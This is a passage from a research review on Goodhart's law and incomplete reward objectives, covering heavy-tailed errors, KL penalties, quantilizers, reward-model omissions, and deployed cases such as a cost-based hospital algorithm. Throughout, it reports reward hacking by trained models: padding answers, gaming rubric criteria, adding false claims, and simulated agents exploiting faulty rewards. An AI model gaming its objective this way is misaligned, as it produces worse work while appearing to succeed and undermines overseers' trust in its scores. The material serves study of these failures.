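*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) allows true value to be unbounded, and considers selecting every option above a threshold instead of the best of N. If the error's tail is thin enough, expected true value rises without limit as the threshold rises. Expected true value returns to average if the error is independent of true value, meets a condition slightly stronger than having a heavy tail, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that if the error and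 true value both follow power laws and true value has the heavier tail, the proxy remains an excellent guide to true value even at the extreme.

Kwa and colleagues call the return to average "catastrophic Goodhart". It wastes all the effort of selection, but the result is no worse than picking at random, so it isn't catastrophic degradation in the sense used so far.

The decline may also begin far beyond any N that people use. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, when the error followed a t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, value began to fall within 512 options at every level of correlation they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, the tail is technically heavy, but value was still rising at 512 options.

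### Ending up below average

For selection to do worse than chance, bad options must have more extreme errors than good ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has a mean of zero and the same variance for every option, but its tail is heavier for worse options. As selection becomes stricter, the expected true value of the picks falls without limit. Checking the error's mean and variance would not reveal this catastrophic degradation.

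The errors don't need heavy tails for this to happen. According to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), selection among normally distributed scores first helps and then harms if correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores are more spread out. The top wrong answer catches up with the top correct one at roughly

N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²),

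where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If correct answers score 1 point higher on average and the standard deviations differ by 0.3, this gives about 260 options. If they differ by 0.2, it gives about 270,000, so small errors in measuring the spread make the turning point very hard to predict.

Omitting an attribute could easily produce errors that vary most among bad options. Builders who lay proper foundations have similar costs, while those who cut corners may save a little or a lot, so the cheapest houses come from the second group. When Gui and colleagues simulated errors of this kind, selecting by the proxy did worse than choosing at random. In one failing case, the proxy still put 83% of pairs in the right order.

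*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which the error has a power-law tail and tends to be large when true value is low. Optimising the proxy drives true value to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, contrary to the usual advice that heavier tails are more dangerous. The dependence between error and value can therefore matter as much as the shape of the tail.

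### Penalties on divergence from a reference model

When developers train a language model on a reward model's scores, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, the version they started with. The standard penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the new model to its probability under the reference model. Developers hope that a model that stays close to the reference model's behaviour can't exploit the reward model's errors very much.

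Kwa and colleagues prove that this fails if the reference model's rewards have a heavy tail. For any average reward, however high, some model reaches it with an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference model.

For example, suppose the reference model gets a reward above t with probability 1/t³, and a new model behaves the same way except that it gets rewards above t with probability 10/t. The table also shows the Rényi divergence of order 2, an alternative that puts more weight on large increases in probability.

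| t | How often the new model exceeds t | Rise in average reward | KL divergence | Rényi divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 0.002 | 16.1 |

The more extreme the rewards, the less often the model has to produce answers that earn them, and the smaller the KL penalty. If rewards followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would require a KL divergence of at least 112.5. The second model in the table answers as it did before 9,999 times in 10,000, so the average true value of its answers hardly changes unless the remaining answer is disastrous.

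The theorem proves that such models exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty per unit of divergence, reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, which could produce real improvement. They worry more about the common practice of holding divergence near a target. A model that has reached the target can still raise its reward by making its exploits more extreme, but to keep divergence from growing, it must either exploit less often or let the quality of its other answers slip. Kwa and colleagues argue that once reward is high, letting quality slip yields much more reward than exploiting less often.

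Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, recommend the Rényi penalty. For a broad family of heavy tails, they prove that limiting Rényi divergence also limits how far the proxy reward can rise. In their experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties kept proxy and true reward closer together than the KL penalty did. The penalty contains no information about the missing attribute, so it can limit exploitation of the omission but can't correct the omission itself.

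Bounding the reward would also rule out the theorem's heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can create a new omission, because capped rewards would give a trading system no incentive to avoid making a huge loss even larger.

### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for random text. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

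Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for text that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's responses, and the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to produce it. Producing it 1% of the time would raise average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. This is good evidence, at least in this model, against the exploits that the theorem describes, which gain a lot of reward for little KL divergence, although a better search might still find some.

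But thin tails in the scores do not make selection safe. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with answers that a program could check, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses were worse than average. All six were on the same set of programming problems, and one involved a Starling 7B model, apparently the one whose scores had thin tails. Using it to choose the highest-scoring of 32 programs lowered the share of correct programs by 0.165 compared with choosing at random.

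Across all combinations, the spread of the top scores did not predict which ones had a problem. The true quality of the top-scoring responses predicted this very well, and ordinary rank accuracy did about as well. Researchers should therefore check the quality of the top-scoring responses as well as the shape of the score distribution.

In one test, Gui and colleagues withheld information from a reward model. When they gave the model Tulu only the answers to mathematics problems and not the questions, accuracy peaked at four options instead of 64, then fell by 0.06 at 256. The unfamiliar format, rather than the missing question, probably caused some of this harm, because accuracy no longer fell significantly when they replaced the question with a placeholder and kept the usual format.

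Failures in six of 65 combinations may understate the problem, because 32 options is a small number. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, tested up to 1,024 options on mathematics and multiple-choice questions and found that accuracy under best-of-N typically rose and then fell as the number of options grew.

### Stopping early

If value rises and then falls, the decline can be avoided by stopping at the peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for finding the best number of responses to choose from, using a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, 2023) derives a stopping rule for reinforcement learning that provably avoids the decline.

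Gui and colleagues prove that, as the number of options N grows, true reward changes direction at most as many times as the curve relating true quality to score rank. Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one turning point, whatever the bounded true reward is, which is too strong. Suppose the options in the top 1% by score are good, the rest of the top 10% are bad, the rest of the top half are good, and the bottom half are bad. The chance that the highest-scoring option is good is 41% with one option, 63% with three, 29% with 25 and 99% with 500. Someone who stopped adding options at the first decline would miss the best result.

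Another limitation of stopping is that nobody can see a defect in the tail before reaching it. If the reward model is wrong only about the top 1 in 100,000 responses, a sample of 100 will include such a response about once in a thousand tries, while a sample of 100,000 will include one 63% of the time. Testing the choice among 100 responses therefore gives almost no information about the choice among 100,000.

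El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule that needs no samples from the tail. If the proxy's correlation with true value is r, the share selected should be no smaller than √(1/r² − 1). The smallest share is the top 48% for a correlation of 0.9, 14% for 0.99, and 1% for 0.99995. Omitting one of five uncorrelated, equally weighted attributes gives an r of 0.89, so the smallest share is the top half. With normal scores, a random choice from the top half averages 0.7 standard deviations above the mean in true value, while the option with the highest proxy score out of 1,000 averages 2.9 above. The rule is a sensible precaution against heavy tails, but it sacrifices a lot of value if the tails are thin.

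A cap does less harm if it applies only where tests find a problem. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to choose a cap on N for each combination and the other half to check it. Compared with always choosing the best of 32, the caps raised accuracy by 0.09 in the six problem cases and by less than 0.01 on average over all 65. They had correct answers to compare against, which developers don't have for an attribute that nobody measures.

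### Choosing at random from the top share

Another remedy is to rank the options by the proxy, then choose at random from the top share. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed this method, called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. The options come from a base distribution that people trust, such as the things humans normally do. Choosing from the top 10% makes any option at most ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high. For the top 1%, it is at most a hundred times as high. These limits hold whatever the proxy leaves out and however heavy the tails are.

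Suppose one option in a million is a disaster that gets a perfect score. Choosing the best of a million options picks a disaster 63% of the time, while choosing at random from the top 1% does so once in 10,000 times. Random choice gives much weaker protection when decisions are repeated, since a system that makes 1,000 random choices from the top 1% has about a 10% chance of picking at least one disaster.

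The loss from choosing at random from the top 1% again depends on the tails. In the five-attribute example, if value is a plain sum, the random choice has a full score of 1.7, compared with 3.1 for the best of a million. If low levels of the missing attribute are disastrous, the random choice scores 1.2, about the same as the best of 100. That score doesn't fall as the number of options grows.

Hsu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a cautious rule that favours high-scoring responses only mildly. It avoided the decline at large N but stopped improving early. A rule that adjusts its caution to each prompt worked better, since the distribution of scores varied widely between prompts. Like the quantilizer, it needs someone to set how cautious it should be.

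*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that shrinking the top share that a quantilizer chooses from will seem to improve its performance while increasing the risk, possibly until it suddenly fails. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. The house buyer could use the houses that people have built and lived in. A house picked at random from the cheapest 1% of these will usually have foundations that someone thought adequate. But picking this way offers little protection if those houses are cheap because of their foundations.

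## Learned objectives that lack a dimension: mechanism and experiments

Developers usually train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The model can lack an attribute even if nobody overlooked it, because the choices may contain no usable information about it.

### From choices to a reward

For each prompt, a person sees two answers, A and B, and picks one. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that every answer has a hidden reward r, and that

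P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one two points ahead wins 88%. Developers adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward. Adding the same number to both rewards leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so only differences are meaningful, as with the overall scores of a value model.

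*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same additive model, describing the ideal reward as a weighted sum of the dimensions people care about, r = Σ wᵢzᵢ. A single choice doesn't show which dimension decided it, so training must estimate the weights from patterns across many pairs. An attribute can drop out of the learned reward in three ways.

People may be unable to perceive the attribute when they choose. A customer who asks a shopping chatbot whether a television has a certain socket may be pleased with a wrong "yes" and rate it highly. *RLHS* (2025) points out that feedback on such chatbots usually measures immediate satisfaction rather than how the purchase turned out. It proposes simulating the outcome and showing it to the judge before the judge gives a rating.

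The compared answers may also match on the attribute. If both answers in every pair have the same zₖ, the wₖ term cancels out of r(A) − r(B), and every value of wₖ fits the data equally well. For example, if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the reward model may learn which formats people like but nothing about subtle falsehoods. The house buyer left out foundations for the same reason, since all five houses had sound ones.

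Finally, the attribute may be correlated with others in the data. The reward model can then predict people's choices well without measuring the attribute, by giving that attribute's weight to the correlated ones.

### Where the missing weight goes

Suppose people's true reward is Σ wⱼzⱼ + vm, where m is an attribute the reward model can't measure and v is its weight. In the training data, the other attributes partly predict m:

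m = Σ δⱼzⱼ + e,

where e is the part of m that they can't predict. Substituting this into the true reward gives the omitted-variable formula for the fitted weights:

ŵⱼ = wⱼ + vδⱼ.

Each remaining attribute takes on some of the missing attribute's weight, in proportion to how well it predicts that attribute. This is why omitting noise lowered the tenant's regression weight on cheap rent from 0.4 to 0.08. The formula is exact for ordinary linear regression. In a Bradley–Terry model, e also acts as extra random error, which shrinks all the fitted weights by roughly the same factor and so hardly affects the ranking.

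Suppose people judge answers on accuracy, clarity and length, each measured in standard deviations. Accuracy has a weight of 1 and clarity 0.5. Other things being equal, people slightly prefer short answers, so length has a weight of −0.2. The judges looked up the facts, but the reward model can't check them. In the training data, accurate answers tend to be longer, with a correlation of 0.6, while clarity is unrelated to both. The fitted weight on length is then −0.2 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.4. The table compares this learned model with a hand-built one from which an analyst has deleted accuracy, using the hand-built model's weights before rescaling.

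| | Learned model | Hand-built model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on length | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Weight on clarity | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pairs of ordinary answers ranked correctly | 71% | 60% |
| Change in score if padding adds 5 standard deviations of length | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| Change in true reward from the same padding | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The learned model does better on ordinary answers because length partly predicts accuracy. But a language model in training can lengthen an answer without making it more accurate, and the learned model rewards this padding even though people dislike it. As with the tenant's flats, tests on new pairs from the same source wouldn't reveal the problem. The hand-built model penalises padding, but neither model penalises false statements.

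*Patterning in Practice* (2026) studies this problem in a public preference dataset. Its reward models learned surface cues that actually predict which answer people chose. The proposed repair estimates how each training pair affects this bias toward surface cues, reweights the pairs and retrains the model. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with two possible outputs in which optimising a reward that looked predictive in training lowers the share of acceptable outputs.

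### Early experiments

The most direct early test, *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), simulated a person giving orders to a robot. At each step the robot chose among ten actions, each with ten random features, and the person's reward was a weighted sum of those features. The person's orders were good on average but not always the best. The robot estimated the weights from past orders, then took the action with the highest estimated reward, even if this meant disobeying.

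With the right features, the robot eventually did better than it would have by following the person's orders, even if it also had irrelevant features. But when features were missing, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that including too many features is much safer than including too few.

The features in this simulation were independent, so the remaining weights did not pick up any of the missing features' effect, and reward fell gradually as features were removed. A robot that learns all it can from nine of the ten features gets about 95% of the best possible reward, by the correlation formula for deleted attributes, and one with five features gets about 71%. Missing features do harm when following the person's imperfect orders would have earned more than the robot gets.

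Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect missing features. Some set of weights can nearly always explain a single order, so a robot using their estimation method should almost always agree with the first order it receives. They had the robot obey ten orders and check whether an estimate based on each order alone would have favoured the same action. If the robot often disagreed, it went on obeying. This check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them when none were.

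In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic, diabetes treatment and an Atari game. They made the agents more capable, mainly by using larger neural networks, and measured both the faulty reward and the true one.

| Fault in the reward | Rewards tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
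|---|---|---|---|
| Right attributes, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Different attributes from the true reward | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Attribute measured in only part of the road network | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the epidemic simulation clearly omits an attribute. The agent set the level of social distancing in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. The true reward included health, the economy and political cost, but the faulty one left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but the political cost was high. The true reward fell sharply once the network passed a certain size.

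Most of the other cases are substitutions or wrong weights. In one traffic simulation, the reward was average speed, but the true goal was short journeys. Small networks merged their car onto the motorway, which slowed other drivers a little. Larger networks let the other drivers go faster by stopping the car on the slip road, so its passengers never arrived.

Wrong weights did harm in one of four cases, while the other faults did harm in four of five. Nine cases are too few to prove much, but this fits the earlier clinic example, in which a weight that was far too low did much less harm than a weight of zero. Most of the faulty rewards had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, even when optimising them did harm.

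Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the decline more precisely. Since human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked the scores the large model gave its answers.

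The true score first rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the original language model grew. The score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-N selection and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of that divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula on up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

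Both formulas describe a gradual decline. The true score returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak under best-of-N, and at about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning. If the best-of-N peak came at 100 answers, it would take about 5 million answers to lose the whole gain.

This experiment uses a noisy proxy, not one with a dimension removed. The small reward models received the same text as the large one and learned from labels that reflected everything it measured. They may still have lost some dimensions because they lacked capacity, but the experiment didn't test for that. Simple independent noise can't explain why the true score fell, because with normally distributed errors it would never fall.

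Length may be part of the explanation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall when researchers trained language models on human choices without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, as the omitted-variable formula would predict for models that can't represent subtler features. But correcting for length didn't prevent the decline.

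### Removing one term from the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) make the cleanest recent comparison in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer questions using supplied paragraphs, some of which lacked the necessary information. One version of the reward gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other subtracted from this a miscalibration penalty, (q − c)², where q is the model's reported confidence and c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

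Calibration error is the average gap between reported confidence and actual accuracy. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's results, gives the average full reward, including the penalty.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Questions like those in training* | | | |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | −0.13 |
| Trained on correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.26 |
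| Trained on both | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| *Six other sets of questions* | | | |
| Before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Trained on correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Trained on both | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.35 |

Omitting calibration lost 0.15 of the full reward on familiar questions, but the model was still much better than before training. On unfamiliar questions, it ended up worse than before training, though only slightly. Whether the degradation counts as graceful or catastrophic therefore depends on the questions.

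Calibration became almost as poor as it could be. In both halves of the table, the calibration error of the model trained on correctness alone equals its share of wrong answers, as it would if the model reported nearly 100% confidence every time. Its reported confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The original model was only slightly better at this, so training could make it only slightly worse.

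In this case the missing attribute, calibration, doesn't compete with accuracy, the one in the reward. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the best confidence to report is p, which gives an expected full reward of p². This rises with p, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Including calibration therefore barely reduces accuracy, whereas attributes that share a budget trade off against each other.

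The comparison has one flaw. The correctness-only model didn't have to report its confidence during training, so it lacked practice as well as an incentive.

Many other papers, on widely different systems, remove parts of a reward to show that each part helps. *LatentWeave* (2026) refines a model's internal representation as it answers questions about images. *SpecRL* (2026) trains a model to write formal specifications, which describe precisely what a program should do. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) concerns models that use software tools, *LiveThinking* (2025) concerns an assistant for online shopping broadcasts, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) covers lessons from training with reinforcement learning.

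| Study | Removed from the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *LatentWeave* | Correctness | Accuracy down 1.8 to 1.9 points |
| *LatentWeave* | Consistency, completeness or understanding | Accuracy down 0.4 to 1.1 points |
| *SpecRL* | Completeness | Completeness down 14.1% with one attempt, 11.8% with eight |
| *Synthesize and Reward* | Correct tool names | Down 6.0 points on one test, 2.4 on another |
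| *Synthesize and Reward* | Correct inputs to tools | Down 4.2 points on one test, up on another |
| *LiveThinking* | Helpfulness | Correctness 87.3 instead of 91.5 |
| *What Broke & Why* | Everything except the answer's score | Training collapsed by about step 600 |

Removing one term usually did modest damage, but removing all the supporting terms at once led to collapse, and the model began calling tools excessively. SpecRL also shows the difference between a useful attribute and an essential one. Removing the completeness reward weakened the specifications, but without the reward for passing formal verification, the model could produce specifications that did well on the tests yet were useless for verifying programs.

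These results warrant some caution because researchers choose terms they expect to help, then run the test partly to justify them. Most also measure overall performance, which can hide a decline in the quality they removed. In the shopping assistant, for example, removing helpfulness made the model overcautious and lowered its correctness.

### Qualities that the judges or the checklist leave out

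Other experiments optimise a plausible but incomplete objective and then check what happened to the attributes it leaves out. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model played an audience of 20 people, who chose the message they preferred. The audience saw the messages but not the product descriptions, biographies or news articles they were based on, so it couldn't check whether the messages were true.

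El and Zou then used a different language model to look for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training on the audience's choices and comments.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populism in elections | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
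| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models were instructed to be truthful. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, and the other changes are at most about three percentage points. The models were trained for only one pass through the data, so the results don't show whether the rates would have kept rising with more training.

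This experiment is a realistic case of judges who can't perceive an attribute. But it has no comparison condition where the audience could check the facts, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the omission. Training on persuasive messages might have changed the models' style in other harmful ways.

Much of the work in 2026 uses rubrics, which are checklists of criteria for each prompt. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the criteria met. A rubric scored this way is an additive value model that researchers can inspect line by line.

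Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated two faults that earlier experiments had mixed together. The judge can wrongly credit a criterion, which makes the reward noisy, or the rubric can leave out something that matters. They measured the first fault by comparing the training judge with three leading models applying the same rubric, and the second by having strong judges compare answers both with and without the rubric.

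With a weak judge, the first fault grew steadily. By the end of training on medical questions, all three leading models rejected 65% of newly credited criteria, up from 39% at the start. On a separate medical benchmark, quality peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a strong judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%, and benchmark quality was still improving at the end.

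The strong judge didn't fix the second fault. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The table shows how the trained model's ratings changed on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
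| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for criteria that rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% was for criteria that rewarded avoiding something or checked that a claim was true. During training, the share of the first kind that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew much longer and included more false claims.

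This supports the idea that optimisation sacrifices attributes the objective omits, and conciseness clearly competes with what the rubrics reward. However, Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model per setting and didn't train another with penalties for padding or falsehood. They describe their evidence on the cause as correlational.

### Listing a criterion without protecting it

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that adding up the criteria causes much of the harm. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, then tested it against physicians' criteria held out of training. These criteria measure "appropriateness", or whether the answer gets the important decision right, for example by making an emergency referral clear. Appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, while the rubric score, or "coverage", rose from 26.6 to 32.1.

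In a repeat of the training, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by the end, so over 60% of the decline came in the first sixth of the run. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote over 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria.

To find the cause, the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording the answer changed it. The rubrics did include important decisions, but each was one criterion among many, and the model could easily make up for missing one.

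The researchers then trained models on the same prompts with different rewards.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria added up, answers limited to half the length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that count only if all are met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall judgment | 36.7 | 34.9 |
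| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |

Replacing the sum with grouped criteria recovered about a third of the loss, with the criteria's wording unchanged. Failing one criterion makes its whole group worthless, so grouping works like a product. This is the best experimental evidence so far that an additive reward can fail even when it includes the important attribute. Shorter answers and new weights hardly helped. Ordinary training on example answers from the same collection raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the medical data did not cause the loss.

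Removing the failure clauses directly tests the effect of a missing dimension. A typical clause cancels a group's credit if the answer delays urgent care, which the original criteria didn't forbid. Removing the clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, less than the 8.9 points that grouping recovered. With only three training runs for each reward, that drop could be mostly chance.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the omissions were the main problem, but the sum and the omissions probably both mattered. Even the best of the new rewards left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model, and these rewards still gave credit for adding relevant material that nobody had asked for. A reward with an explicit penalty for unnecessary material might close more of the gap, but neither paper tested one.

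The effect also depends heavily on the task. In a comparison across subjects, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers couldn't explain the improvement in writing. The science result is uncertain because, of two judges who compared answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model 90% of the time and the other 1%.

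### Adding criteria during training

If omissions cause the harm, adding the missing criteria should help. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that compares pairs of answers during training and turns the differences into new criteria. The method improved results on separate human-written rubrics. It also worked better than adding a fixed set of general criteria, probably because the new criteria were based on what the model was doing.

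*RARE* (2026) ran a better-controlled test on video script writing. At three points in training, it split the run into two branches, one keeping the old rubric and the other using a revised one. Both branches started from the same model and used the same data order. After 20 more steps, the branches with revised rubrics wrote better scripts. This isolates the effect of the revision, although a revision can change several criteria at once.

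The researchers revised the rubrics because criteria stopped being informative as the model improved. Once all eight answers to a prompt met a criterion, it could no longer distinguish between them. This is the same problem as comparing answers that don't differ in an attribute, except that here it develops during training. It is less dangerous than permanently omitting an attribute, because the criterion starts to matter again as soon as some answers fail it.

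*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes almost the opposite remedy, which is to ignore a random selection of criteria at each step. Every criterion still counts over many steps, so the method doesn't permanently remove a dimension. It is meant to stop a model from relying on one criterion that the judge scores inaccurately. It addresses noise in the reward but can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote.

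### Whether stronger models do better

A stronger judge or reward model generally helps, but the evidence on stronger models being trained is mixed.

| Study | What the researchers made stronger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | The agent | True reward often fell, sometimes suddenly |
| Gao and colleagues | The language model, from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters | Smaller gain, but the decline began at almost the same KL divergence |
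| Gao and colleagues | The reward model | Higher true reward |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | The language model, from 7 to 14 and 32 billion parameters | Wrongly credited criteria increased by about 25 points at every size |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | The judge | Overall quality fell by 0.95 instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | The language model, from 4 to 8 billion parameters | Appropriateness after training on the sum was 29.5 instead of 26.0 |

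The difference may come from how hard the faults are to exploit. Any language model can pad an answer with disclaimers, so extra ability adds little. In the epidemic simulation, restricting people before infections became visible took more skill, and only larger networks learned to do it. If this explanation is right, tests on small models can reveal only the easy exploits.

The language models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and all were much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. In the epidemic simulation, two of their three main detectors were either little better than chance or worse than chance. None of the three worked well in every simulation.

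## Deployed systems whose objective left something out

Companies have also deployed systems with incomplete objectives to real people, on a much larger scale than any experiment. The best-documented cases are a hospital algorithm, a social media feed and two faults in ChatGPT. The hospital algorithm is closest to ordinary decision analysis because it ranked a fixed set of patients and could not change them.

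### Predicting cost instead of need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. To choose the patients, they use commercial algorithms that score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used one that predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year. The data included the scores, later costs and later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The top 3% by score qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered the rest of the top 45%.

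The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5%, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score needed to qualify automatically, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Among people with the same number of illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, probably because they had poorer access to care and less trust in it. In value-model terms, the objective substituted cost for health, so it left out any need that had never led to a bill.

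To test this, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms on the same hospital's data that differed only in the target they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm ranked highest.

| What the algorithm predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
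| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A random 3% of patients would have about 3% of the chronic conditions. If the aim is to reach as much illness as possible, choosing patients by cost therefore gives about 64% of the improvement over random choice that choosing by illness gives. The average loss is moderate, but it falls disproportionately on Black patients.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the target with an index of health and cost, and kept the rest of the method the same, the excess fell to 7,758, a drop of 84%. These results come from past data. The paper mentions a hope of including such changes in a later version, but doesn't report a release.

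A more famous figure from the paper, a rise in the proportion of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that swapped healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, present the rise as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but none of the retrained algorithms came near 46.5%. Their main argument, that an audit can certify a faulty system if it starts after an institution has chosen the objective, still holds. An audit of cost predictions would have passed this system.

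Human review didn't help much. Doctors could see their patients' records, yet 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and enrolling those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

### Ranking posts by engagement

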